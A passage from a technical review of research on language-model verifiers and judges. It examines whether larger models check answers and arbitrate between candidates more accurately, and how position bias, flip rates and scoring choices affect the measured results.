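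One of their cases shows how a strong verifier can overrule a weaker solver that is right. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the chance that the bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob's bag holds six balls, two of them the same colour. Returning either of those two makes the bags match again, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B got this right. GPT-4o, as verifier, assumed that Bob had to return the exact ball Alice had moved, gave the answer as 1/5 and rejected the solution.

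To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's written checks of correct answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake in its own solution. The share was lower on easier problems. The other 61% or so had a different cause or contained a mistake that GPT-4.1-mini missed, so faulty re-solving explains a large share of the wrongful rejections, but perhaps not most of them.

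Re-solving can make a verifier worse than a coin toss, as happened on the hard ordinary-language problems. If a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right answer, for a TPR of 0. A solver's wrong answer matches the verifier's half the time, so the TNR is 0.5 and balanced accuracy is 0.25. With ten options or an open-ended answer, such matches are rarer and balanced accuracy stays closer to 0.5.

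### Accepting a strong solver's wrong answers

Wrong answers are harder to catch when they come from a better solver. When Qwen2.5-72B verified mathematics answers, its true negative rate (TNR) was 0.68 on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and only 0.17 on answers from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared solvers only on problems that every solver got wrong at least once, so differences in which problems the solvers got wrong don't explain the drop.

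The effect on a group depends on what the verifier lets through. If a share p of the candidates are right, then the share of accepted candidates that are right, called precision, is

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)).

Take 100 candidates from each solver, 50 of them right, and assume that the verifier accepts 90% of right answers in both cases:

| Solver | TNR | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
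|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 45 | 16 | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17 | 45 | 41.5 | 52% |

Filtering raises the share of correct answers in Llama's pool from 50% to 74%, but barely changes the share in Qwen3's. Even if the verifier accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, only about 55% of the answers it accepted would be correct. In practice, the stronger solver's pool would start with far more correct answers. If 90% were correct, filtering at the verifier's actual true and false positive rates would raise that to 90.7%.

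Suppose a group's strongest agent is wrong and a weaker one is right. By these figures, the verifier accepts the strong agent's wrong answer 83% of the time and the weak agent's right answer about 90% of the time, so it will often accept both and fail to decide between them.

Re-solving can't easily account for the 83%, because Qwen2.5-72B would have had to arrive independently at the same wrong answer that often, and mathematics problems usually allow many wrong answers. It seems more likely that the verifier accepts wrong solutions because they are well written. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for superficial faults such as contradictions, basic slips and missing conclusions. Answers from better solvers had fewer of these faults, which gives this explanation some support.

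One of Llama-3.1-8B's answers contains an obvious fault of this sort. The question was how likely two people are to get an even sum if each picks one of the first six primes at random. Llama correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the answer. A verifier can notice this contradiction without knowing that the correct probability is 13/18. Strong solvers, by contrast, tend to make a mistake early, such as leaving out a case, and then reason consistently from it.

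How much a larger verifier helps depends on the problem and the solver. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B by keeping only the answers each verifier accepted and measuring how much the solver's average accuracy rose. GPT-4o had a clear advantage on moderately difficult problems answered by weak and medium solvers. The advantage shrank on very easy problems, on very hard ones and on answers from the strongest solver. Verification also helped least in these cases. With the strongest solver, neither verifier improved accuracy by more than about 10 points. On the ordinary-language problems, Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of that solver's wrong answers than GPT-4o did, but GPT-4o stayed slightly ahead overall because it accepted more right ones. The results therefore show that the larger verifier isn't much better for a strong group, but not that a small one is good enough.

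Weak solvers gain the most from a strong verifier. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B, but only 2.5 points more accurate after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. This seems to conflict with Cobbe and colleagues' finding that a small solver with a large verifier does poorly. However, a verifier can only keep right answers that the solver has produced, and the two Gemma models are much closer in ability on these problems than the two GPT-3 models in that study were on theirs.

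On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B's answers were right 93.8% of the time, and the ones GPT-4o accepted were right 95.4% of the time. GPT-4o scored 95.2% when it solved the problems itself. It used an average of 193 tokens (word fragments) to check an answer and 482 to write one, so checking uses fewer tokens if a system stops at the first accepted answer. An arbiter that checks all five candidates in a group would use about 965 tokens, twice as many as GPT-4o uses to solve the problem alone, for practically the same accuracy.

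### What verification adds

The worked example suggests a better measure than accuracy for comparing verifiers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses verifier gain, which is the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy, much like the gap that Song and colleagues measured. In the example, the gain is 74 − 50 = 24 points for Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 2 points for Qwen3-32B's. Verifier gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept answering until the verifier accepted an answer. Lu and colleagues tested the estimate by running this procedure with 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted gains matched the actual gains well, and more closely with ten attempts than with three.

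The main study covers 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic puzzles, science and common knowledge. It separates cases where a model checks its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from other families. The third case comes closest to isolating the effect of the verifier's size, because every model in a family then checks the same set of solvers. When models check their own answers, the solver changes along with the verifier. When they check others in their family, the largest model checks only smaller ones and the smallest checks only larger ones.

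Larger verifiers were more accurate and rejected fewer right answers in all three situations. But they often accepted a larger share of wrong answers (a higher false positive rate), for example when models in the DeepSeek family checked one another. This is surprising because the larger models in that comparison had weaker solvers to check.

The gains from verification varied with how often models accepted wrong answers. Better solvers gained no more than weaker ones from checking their own answers, and slightly more from checking other models in their family. The largest gains came from checking models from other families, where better solvers also accepted slightly fewer wrong answers. Judging by these trends, a larger arbiter is most useful when the agents it oversees aren't copies of it or models from the same family.

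Accuracy can improve with size even when gain does not. If a small model gets 60% of problems right, a large one gets 90% right, and each accepts every answer it writes, their verdicts are 60% and 90% accurate. Both have a gain of zero, because accepting every answer adds nothing. A study that reported only accuracy would make the larger model look 30 points better at verification.

Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant and, in recent models, trains it to reason at length. Post-training raised solving accuracy by 8.2% for the Qwen2.5 family and 35.4% for Qwen3. Afterward, both families accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking their own answers. But both, especially Qwen3, became better at checking answers from other model families.

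One possible reason is that these models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. If so, a second check by the same model would find few errors that the first had missed. This could also explain why Song and colleagues, who studied older models, found that self-verification helped more as training computation grew. The evidence is thin, though, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything. The explanation also can't account for the decline in Qwen2.5, which rarely wrote such phrases even after post-training. *Beyond Solving*, the version of the study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, attributes the effect to post-training in general. That fits the Qwen2.5 result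 better than the earlier version, which specified reasoning post-training.

Lu and colleagues converted solutions into numerical representations of their meaning and measured how similar the solver's and verifier's solutions were on average. The more similar they were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. When the two models came from different families, greater similarity also went with a clearly lower gain. Family labels are only a rough guide to similarity, because the study counts its DeepSeek models as a separate family even though they are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained. The average for "other families" therefore includes some close relatives, and an unrelated verifier may do better than that average suggests.

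At every model size, mathematics, sudoku and logical satisfiability problems (finding true-or-false values that make a formula true) gave larger gains than science, social science or common-knowledge questions. The small gains on factual questions fit Song and colleagues' results on trivia. Matrix multiplication also gave smaller gains, probably because a model checks the product by multiplying again.

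The smallest models are hard to compare across the two studies because the studies scored unusable outputs differently. Lu and colleagues discarded any output without a clearly marked answer or verdict, while Zhou and colleagues counted an unreadable verdict as half an acceptance. Small models probably fail to give a usable verdict more often than larger ones, so discarding those failures would make them look more dependable than they would be in a working system.

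### Shorter ladders

Several projects test verifiers of different sizes as a secondary experiment. Two of them use Qwen3 models, so their results can be compared.

The first study, *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), introduces a verifier that checks a mathematical solution twice, forwards from the premises and backwards from the conclusion, and can run code to test calculations. It scores 128 candidate solutions, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. All verifiers score the same candidates.

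The other study, *LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), trained models to answer questions about long documents and rewarded them for quoting useful passages. Its verifier measures how much easier a quoted passage is to predict, word by word, once the verifier has the question and the document. It never judges an answer. The scores below are those of the trained models on LongBench v2, a test of long-document reading.

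| Verifier | Zhang and colleagues: competition mathematics | Zhang and colleagues: Chinese entrance exam | Yu and colleagues: 8-billion reader | Yu and colleagues: 4-billion reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.2% | 43.1% | – | – |
| 1.7 billion | 68.0% | 48.3% | 34.6% | 35.1% |
| 4 billion | 79.0% | 57.4% | 36.2% | 35.4% |
| 32 billion | – | – | 36.8% | 36.1% |

The apparent steep, accelerating benefit from size in the mathematics columns is doubtful at the last step, from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues describe the verifiers as untrained, but their scores for the 4-billion model are identical to those they report elsewhere for the version they had trained to verify. In a separate test, their training-free method improved on the plain 4-billion model by at most 2.6 points on the entrance exam. An untrained 4-billion verifier would therefore score no more than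 about 54.5%, so at most 6 of the 9 points between 1.7 and 4 billion come from size. The step from 0.6 to 1.7 billion does not have this problem and adds 5 to 6 points.

Size also matters less in that study than how the verifier works. A 70-billion-parameter model that gives each solution a single score, without written reasoning, reached 55.4% on the same competition problems, which is lower than the 0.6-billion-parameter verifier's result.

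Yu and colleagues conclude that the benefit saturates at about 4 billion parameters, and they chose that size because a larger verifier would slow training for little improvement. That is a sensible engineering choice, but the data are too coarse to show a plateau. The benchmark has 503 questions, and going from a 4-billion to a 32-billion verifier gains about three questions for either reader. For the 4-billion reader, that gain is larger than the one from 1.7 to 4 billion, though the increase in size is also much larger. All the differences are small enough that another training run might reorder them. The table does show that an eightfold increase in verifier size improved results very little on this task.

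In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) test verifiers in a setting closer to an arbiter's work. An agent handles airline customers, and a verifier reads the conversation before the agent books, changes or cancels anything. The verifier either allows the action or blocks it and explains which step the company's policy still requires. A task counts as passed only if the agent succeeds in all four trials. With GPT 5.4 in both roles, the pass rate on 50 tasks rose 12 points, from 46% to 58%. With the smaller GPT 5.4-mini in both roles, it rose 16 points.

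This result doesn't show that the mini model is the better verifier, because the agent changed along with it. A weaker agent makes more mistakes for a verifier to catch, and Gemma2-9B likewise gained more from GPT-4o than the larger Gemma model did. The two improvements also differ by only two tasks out of 50.

These results show both kinds of verifier error. In 24 of the tasks, the customer wanted something against policy and the agent had to refuse. GPT 5.4 refused correctly in all of them with the verifier, up from 75% without it. In the other 26 tasks, the agent had to carry out a legitimate request, and the pass rate was 19% with or without the verifier.

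The information a verifier receives may matter more than its size. Kang and colleagues tested a simpler version of the same GPT 5.4 verifier, which relied on the policy text alone, without the conversation. Correct refusals in single trials rose slightly, from 96% to 99%, so a test of only forbidden requests would have shown an improvement. But the agent completed none of its 104 attempts at legitimate requests, compared with 26% when the verifier had access to the conversation. Without evidence that the customer had confirmed a booking, the verifier could not tell a proper action from an improper one.

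### Why the ladders disagree

These seemingly contradictory results make more sense if the benefit of a larger verifier depends on how its ability compares with what the check requires. A verifier far below that level gains little from a modest increase in size because it still can't follow the problem. A verifier near that level can settle more cases with each increase, while one well above it has little left to gain.

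Each study covers a different part of that range. Zhou and colleagues' hard problems were mostly too difficult for their verifiers, but some verifiers could handle the medium ones. The smallest verifiers in *AgentV-RL* were weak enough that a few billion more parameters helped a great deal. The task in *LongR* is only to estimate how predictable a passage is, which a 4-billion-parameter model apparently does almost as well as a 32-billion-parameter one. In Song and colleagues' sudoku test, filtering helped only with the largest model, which had 72 billion parameters.

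Checking an answer can also be harder than solving the problem. When a strong solver makes a rare mistake on an easy problem, the error may be harder to find than the solution itself. Verification therefore gets harder as solvers improve, even if the questions stay the same. A larger model checking its own answers is a better verifier, but it is also checking the work of a better solver. That would explain why Lu and colleagues found that larger models gained more from checking other families' answers but not from checking their own.

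This explanation is weak because it can be fitted to almost any result afterwards. A flat ladder, for example, can be explained by saying that the verifiers were too weak or that they were already good enough. Zhou and colleagues come closest to an independent test with their difficulty bands, because they measured difficulty from the solvers' results before looking at verification. But they used the same 15 models to set the difficulty and to verify answers.

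A developer can choose a verifier by testing the candidates on sample problems. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B on half the problems in a difficulty band, comparing their balanced accuracy on answers known to be right or wrong, and used the result to choose a verifier for the other half. On the hardest problems, the two scored nearly the same, and using GPT-4o on the other half made little difference. On somewhat easier problems, GPT-4o scored clearly higher in the test and produced substantially better results on the other half. The test requires an answer key for the sample problems and answers from the solvers the group will use, since a verifier that catches Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes may miss most of Qwen3-32B's.

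## Do larger judges choose better once option order is reversed?

Unlike a verifier, which reads one answer at a time, an arbiter often has to compare answers side by side, so one must come first. In the passenger list example, a judge might read the code that returns 28.1 before or after the code that returns 29.9. The order doesn't affect which is right, but many judges change their verdict when it is reversed, a tendency researchers call position bias. A larger judge could score better than a smaller one because it recognises more right answers, because the order affects it less, or both.

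### Measuring position bias

Position bias probably comes partly from how language models process text. Most work from left to right, so the first response can affect how a model processes the second, but not the reverse. The model also receives information about each word's position. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites work that removed position bias by changing these two mechanisms inside open models, which supports this explanation. The explanation doesn't establish which position a judge will favour, though. Some judges favour the first response and others the last, and the same judge can favour different positions on different tasks.

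To detect the bias, a researcher shows the judge a pair of responses, then shows the same pair in the opposite order. A judge that answers "A" both times has picked a different response each time. Reversal swaps the labels along with the positions, so it can't show whether the judge favours the first place or the letter A. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the preferred response changes, and position consistency is the share on which it stays the same. For longer lists, Shi and colleagues rotate the candidates until each has appeared in every position once, and they count the judge as consistent only if the same candidate wins every time.

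Their measure of direction is preference fairness. If a judge flips towards the first response on p pairs out of n, and towards the last on r pairs, their formula simplifies to

preference fairness = (r − p)/n.

The score runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first response to 1 for one that always picks the last. A judge whose flips balance scores 0, even if it flips often. On DevBench, a set of software development tasks, Claude 3 Haiku chose the same response in both orders for only 23% of pairs and scored 0.75, so nearly all of its flips favored the last response.

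A verdict can also flip at random. A judge that tosses a coin will change its verdict on half the pairs whether or not the order is reversed. To separate randomness from the effect of order, a researcher has to repeat the judgment in the same order. Shi and colleagues ran each query in a sample three times and recorded the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. Repetition stability is the average of these shares.

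That number looks higher than it is. With three runs and two options, at least two runs must agree, so a coin-tosser scores 0.75. A more useful figure is how often two runs in the same order disagree, which works out at twice the shortfall from 1. A stability of 0.95 therefore means that about 10% of verdicts change for no reason at all. The table applies this to some of the 15 judges that Shi and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions:

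| Judge | Repetition stability | Verdicts that change in the same order | Verdicts that change when reversed | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0% | 24% | −0.12 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 6% | 18% | 0.02 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 10% | 30% | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 0.90 | 20% | 24% | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | unclear | 31% | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 8% | 20% | −0.05 |
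| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.93 | 14% | 23% | 0.10 |

GPT-4o and o1-mini have the same flip rate for different reasons. GPT-4o almost never changes its verdict unless the order changes, so its flips come from position, while most of o1-mini's flips could be random. Shi and colleagues conclude that the position bias of capable judges isn't due to chance, which fits most of their judges but not o1-mini.

The three Llama models allow a rough comparison by size. The flip rate drops from 31% at 8 billion parameters to 20% at 70 billion, then rises to 23% at 405 billion. On DevBench the figures are 53%, 11% and 21%. The 70-billion model is from a later release than the other two, which may explain why it flips less often than the largest. The 8-billion model failed to give a usable verdict on a quarter of the MT-Bench queries, so its stability score means little.

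### One hundred pairs

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of responses in both orders. It is consistent on 70 pairs and right on 56 of those. On the other 30, it always picks whichever response comes first. Its accuracy depends on how the researcher counts:

| Scoring rule | This judge | A coin-tosser | A judge that always picks the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 56% | 25% | 0% |
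| Average of the two orders | 71% | 50% | 50% |
| One order, with the right response first in 18 of the 30 | 74% | 50% | depends on the order |

Each of the 30 flipped pairs is right in one order and wrong in the other, so averaging the two orders gives 56 + 15 = 71. A researcher who shows only one order gets 56 + 18 = 74 if the right response comes first in 18 of those pairs, and 56 + 12 = 68 with the order reversed. This six-point gap, from the same judge, is about as large as many of the gains that studies attribute to a bigger model.

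In general, if c is the share of pairs a judge gets right in both orders and f is its flip rate,

average accuracy = c + f/2.

Readers can therefore usually calculate c from a study that reports accuracy and flip rate. The both-orders score is the strictest of the three and has the lowest baseline, since a judge that guesses at random gets 25%. A low flip rate alone doesn't show that a judge is good, because a judge that always picks the wrong response, whatever the order, never flips.

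### Qwen3 from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the responses fixed and changed the judge. The judges were four Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a series of four releases from the Chinese developer MiniMax, M2 to M2.7. Two further models, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, served as references.

The four datasets have different kinds of labels. LLMBar has 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't, and many of the wrong responses are deliberately attractive. PandaLM (894 pairs) and Chatbot Arena (1,997 pairs) record which response people preferred. Judge's Verdict has 200 answers to technical questions, which the judge grades one at a time on a three-level scale, so there is no option order to reverse.

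| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

Larger judges were much more accurate on LLMBar, somewhat more accurate on Chatbot Arena and no more accurate on the other two datasets. Most of the LLMBar gain came among the smallest models, with accuracy rising from 46.3% at 1.7 billion parameters to 61.7% at 4 billion. After a correction for testing many steps at once, this was the only significant step, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. Yang and colleagues compared only neighbouring models, so they could have missed a slow gain from 4 to 32 billion. No step between MiniMax releases changed pairwise accuracy by more than 2.2 points.

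Reversing the option order on LLMBar changed Qwen3-1.7B's verdict on 32.0% of pairs and the MiniMax judges' verdicts on 11.7% to 14.7%. The newest MiniMax release, M2.7, was at the top of that range.

These figures allow a rough estimate for the Qwen3 models, assuming that the right response came first about half the time, so that the reported accuracy is close to the average of the two orders. Qwen3-1.7B then got 46.3 − 16 = 30% of pairs right in both orders, barely more than random guessing in each order would achieve. If Qwen3-32B flipped no more often than that, it got at least 67.8 − 16 = 52% right in both orders. So the larger judge chooses much better after reversal on this dataset.

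Position bias isn't the smaller judge's main weakness either. It chose the same response in both orders on 68% of pairs, but on more than half of those it chose the attractive wrong one. Even if Qwen3-32B never changed its choice when the order was reversed, that could account for only 16 points of its 21.5-point advantage. The rest must come from pairs that the smaller judge got wrong in both orders.

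### Is the link between accuracy and flip rate real?

Across their eight Qwen3 and MiniMax judges, Yang and colleagues found that flip rate fell almost linearly as LLMBar accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.957. They present this as an association and warn that it rests on one dataset and one set of models. Some of the correlation would appear even if more accurate judges were no less biased.

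If a judge flips its choice when the option order is reversed, it is wrong in one of the two orders, so its accuracy on that pair is 50%. A judge with an average accuracy of 90% can therefore flip on at most 20% of pairs, and a judge with 70% accuracy on at most 60%. Higher accuracy lowers the maximum flip rate regardless of what the judge does when it is unsure.

If three judges know the answer to 40%, 60% and 80% of pairs, and always pick the first response when they don't know, their flip rates are 60%, 40% and 20%, and their accuracies are 70%, 80% and 90%. The correlation between flip rate and accuracy is exactly −1 because the more accurate judges are unsure less often, even though all three have the same habit when unsure.

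The eight judges also provide less evidence than eight independent ones would. The four MiniMax releases have such similar accuracy and flip rates that they amount to little more than one point on the graph, and they come from a different developer than the other four. A difference between the two families could produce much of the correlation.

Shi and colleagues' analysis has a similar problem. They report that judges are more consistent when the quality gap between two responses is larger. But they measure quality by how often the judges pick a model's responses, and they count every flip as a tie. A judge that flips on most pairs will therefore make the two models look equally good, so a large gap can appear only where flips are rare.

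One way around this arithmetic problem is to exclude the pairs that a judge gets right in both orders and calculate what share of the rest are flips. In the thought experiment, this share is 100% for all three judges, as expected for judges with the same habit. For Qwen3-1.7B, it is 46%. The flip rates of the larger Qwen3 models appear only in a graph, so the share can't be compared across the Qwen3 models, but another study gives figures for several judges on the same pairs.

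### A ladder that goes flat

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested decision models, a new kind of language model that gives a probability for each option in a single step and writes no text. Three models from the open Kev family, with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters, each judged the 419 pairs of LLMBar and 350 pairs from JudgeBench, in which one response is correct and the other is not. Two other developers, Perplexity and Cloudflare, each supplied a smaller and a larger decision model. Accuracy here is based on the choice made after averaging the judge's probabilities over both option orders.

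| Judge | Parameters | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench flip rate | LLMBar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev | 0.8 billion | 54.0% | 68.0% | 48.4% |
| Kev | 4 billion | 66.6% | 38.6% | 71.8% |
| Kev | 9 billion | 69.1% | 38.3% | 74.7% |
| pplx-flash 1.2 (Perplexity) | 4.5 billion | 70.0% | 23.1% | 75.2% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 (Perplexity) | 27 billion | 81.1% | 7.7% | 87.1% |
| Clef-flash (Cloudflare) | 9 billion | 68.0% | 26.9% | 70.4% |
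| Clef (Cloudflare) | 27 billion | 76.0% | 21.1% | 64.0% |

Kev's flip rate falls by almost 30 points from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, but barely changes from 4 to 9 billion, where the difference is a single pair out of 350. Subramanian's statement that the rate does not decrease with size is therefore true only of the second range. The smallest Kev flips on 68% of pairs, whereas random answers would give 50%, so it favours one position. The improvement with size follows much the same pattern as in Yang and colleagues' accuracy results, with a large gain at the smallest sizes and little after that.

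Kev-4B starts from Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a raw model with no training as an assistant or judge. Subramanian ran the same test on that base model, and it flipped on 40.0% of JudgeBench pairs. Kev's training raised LLMBar accuracy by almost 22 points but barely changed the JudgeBench flip rate. The ordinary assistant version of Qwen3.5-4B flipped on 43.1%. However, pplx-flash, which is from the same base family and about the same size, flips on only 23.1%, so the flip rate isn't built into the base model. Perplexity's training therefore did more to reduce position bias than doubling Kev's size did.

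The Perplexity and Cloudflare pairs show that size can still matter above 4 billion parameters. Perplexity's larger model flips a third as often as its smaller one. Cloudflare's larger model improves much less on its smaller one, and does worse than it on LLMBar. That model seems to have trouble comparing responses rather than understanding them. When Subramanian had the judges score each response separately against a checklist, the larger Clef came out ahead, 81.1% to 78.5%.

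Random variation explains few of these flips. Subramanian gave five of the decision models the same 50 JudgeBench pairs twice, with the options in the same order. Four of them, including pplx-decider, gave the same verdict on each pair both times. The fifth, d1-ultra, changed 2 of 47 verdicts (4.3%), a sizeable fraction of its 9.1% flip rate.

Consistency is also harder to maintain on JudgeBench than on the other tests. Kev-4B flipped on 15.5% to 19.8% of pairs in LLMBar, MT-Bench and RM-Bench, about half its JudgeBench rate. The JudgeBench questions cover mathematics, code, reasoning and professional knowledge. On many of them, a model that writes no reasoning has little basis for choosing, so the order of the options decides its choice. Results from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 support this interpretation, since it flipped on 9.7% of JudgeBench pairs when it answered at once and on 1.4% when it reasoned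 first.

These results also allow a comparison that the Qwen3 ladder lacked, of the share of each judge's failures that were flips. Kev-4B averaged 63.3% in a single order and was right in both orders on 44% of pairs. About two-thirds of the other 56% were flips. The share was 65% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 47% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning, and about 19% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. So better judges seem to rely less on position when they fail, and their lower flip rates aren't explained only by their having fewer failures. It is harder to say whether size is the cause, since neither company publishes parameter counts for these models.

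### Choosing among answers from one solver

When all the agents in a group are copies of one model, their answers tend to be similar, which makes them harder for a judge to tell apart. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured this effect with 650 questions and six answers to each. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different ability, while in the hard set they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every judge saw each pair of answers in both orders and could declare a tie. A pair counts as inconsistent if the two verdicts differ, including when only one is a tie.

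The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was inconsistent on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones. Unlike Shi and colleagues' result, this can't come from the scoring, because the researchers fixed the difficulty before any judge saw the answers. Three of the judges are Qwen3 models from the same round of releases:

| Judge | Total parameters | Parameters in use at a time | Inconsistent, easy set | Inconsistent, hard set |
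|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 16.2% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.8% | 33.1% |

Consistency gets worse and then better as total size increases, but it improves at every step when the models are ordered by the number of parameters in use at a time. Three models are too few to establish which count matters, and the middle one's result is uncertain because Feng and colleagues report a hard-set figure of 64.9% for it in another experiment. The largest model beats the 4-billion-parameter one by 2.8 points on easy pairs and 5.7 on hard ones, a modest gain for almost 60 times as many parameters.

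The JETTS benchmark, from *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), has judges do an arbiter's job. A solver model writes ten responses to each problem, and the judge compares all 45 pairs. The response with the most wins becomes the answer. A check for position bias can turn a comparison into a tie. The study covers ten models already trained as judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and eight solvers with 6.7 to 72 billion.

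The score, called normalised helpfulness, compares the judge's picks with the solver's default response, the one it gives when it always takes the most likely next word:

helpfulness = (judge − default)/(perfect selector − default).

If the default response is right on 60% of problems and a perfect selector would be right on 80%, a judge with a helpfulness of 0.17 is right on 63.4%. A negative score means the group would do better to use the default response instead of the judge's choice.

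| Judge family | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge | 0.035 | 0.171 |
| Skywork-Critic | 0.039 | 0.177 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.193 |

This is one of the cleaner comparisons of size available, because within each family the same developer built both judges from Llama 3.1. The larger judge recovers more than four times as much of the possible gain as the smaller one. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two responses, the two Skywork judges are only about 4 points apart, so a developer choosing by that benchmark would reasonably take the smaller one.

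Zhou and Xu's team suggest that RewardBench is easier because its two responses come from different models, so a judge can often find the better one by its style or formatting. In JETTS, all ten responses come from one solver and look alike. The jump in inconsistency between Feng and colleagues' easy and hard sets fits this explanation. Small judges keep up with large ones when there are surface clues, but fall behind when they have to work out which answer is right.

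The benefit of a larger judge depends on the task and the solver. In mathematics, judges helped more the larger they were relative to the solver, and an 8-billion-parameter judge made a 70-billion-parameter solver's results slightly worse on average. In instruction following, judges of every relative size helped. In coding, pairwise judging made results worse on average, and using a larger judge made no difference. Even the 70-billion-parameter judges reliably beat a simple majority vote only in mathematics, and only with weaker solvers.

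### Correct answers and preferred answers

The contrast between LLMBar and PandaLM in Yang and colleagues' results is part of a wider pattern. Judges differ widely on benchmarks that record which response is correct, and much less on those that record which one people liked. Subramanian's 14 decision models ranged from 66.6% to 84.6% on JudgeBench, but only from 80.2% to 86.3% on MT-Bench pairs where people had a clear preference. The same holds within each developer's range:

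| Smaller to larger or stronger judge | Gain on JudgeBench | Gain on MT-Bench preferences |
|---|---|---|
| pplx-flash to pplx-decider | 11.1 points | 2.9 points |
| Clef-flash to Clef | 8.0 points | 1.9 points |

A likely reason is that people disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can match them. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students judge pairs, with two students seeing each pair in opposite orders. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Those figures mix position bias with ordinary differences of opinion, but both make one person's label on a hard pair an unreliable standard.

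Disagreement among annotators can't fully explain the PandaLM result, however. Yang and colleagues compared judges and people on PandaLM by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The best judge reached 0.753 and people reached 0.920, so judges had room to improve. The Qwen3 models didn't improve as they grew, possibly because they became better at things the annotators cared little about. On Judge's Verdict, by contrast, the best judge agreed with people more closely (0.620) than people agreed with each other (0.562), so that benchmark can hardly rank judges.

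Correctness benchmarks are the better guide for an arbiter on factual questions, and larger judges seem to have more of an advantage on them. The budget dispute among five departments is closer to a preference benchmark. If scores on preference benchmarks don't rise with judge size, it may be because a larger judge adds nothing, or because the labels are too noisy to show what it adds.

### Remedies

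Every comparison can be run in both orders, but someone still has to decide what to do when the verdict flips. In the example of 100 pairs, discarding the flips leaves a judge that is right on 56 of 70, or 80%, and no decision on the other 30. An evaluator can accept those gaps, but an arbiter has to decide every pair. Counting a flip as a tie fills the gap, but it only records that the judge's choice changed with the order and, as Shi and colleagues point out, doesn't make the judge any less biased.

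When the judge's choice changes with the order, averaging its probabilities over both orders does only slightly better than a coin toss. For Kev-4B on JudgeBench, averaging raised accuracy from 63.3% to 66.6%. Since 44% of pairs were right in both orders, averaging must have settled about 59% of the flipped pairs correctly. Subramanian also tried three wordings of the question in both orders, six calls instead of two, and accuracy was no higher. Asking the same question repeatedly is no better. Yang and colleagues found that a vote over five samples from Qwen3-1.7B gained less than two points.

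Randomising the order needs only one call per comparison. Across a thousand comparisons, each response comes first about half the time, so the bias favours neither side. This makes randomising a good remedy when ranking models on a benchmark. It doesn't help an arbiter settle a single dispute, because the judge still follows position and the random order decides the winner.

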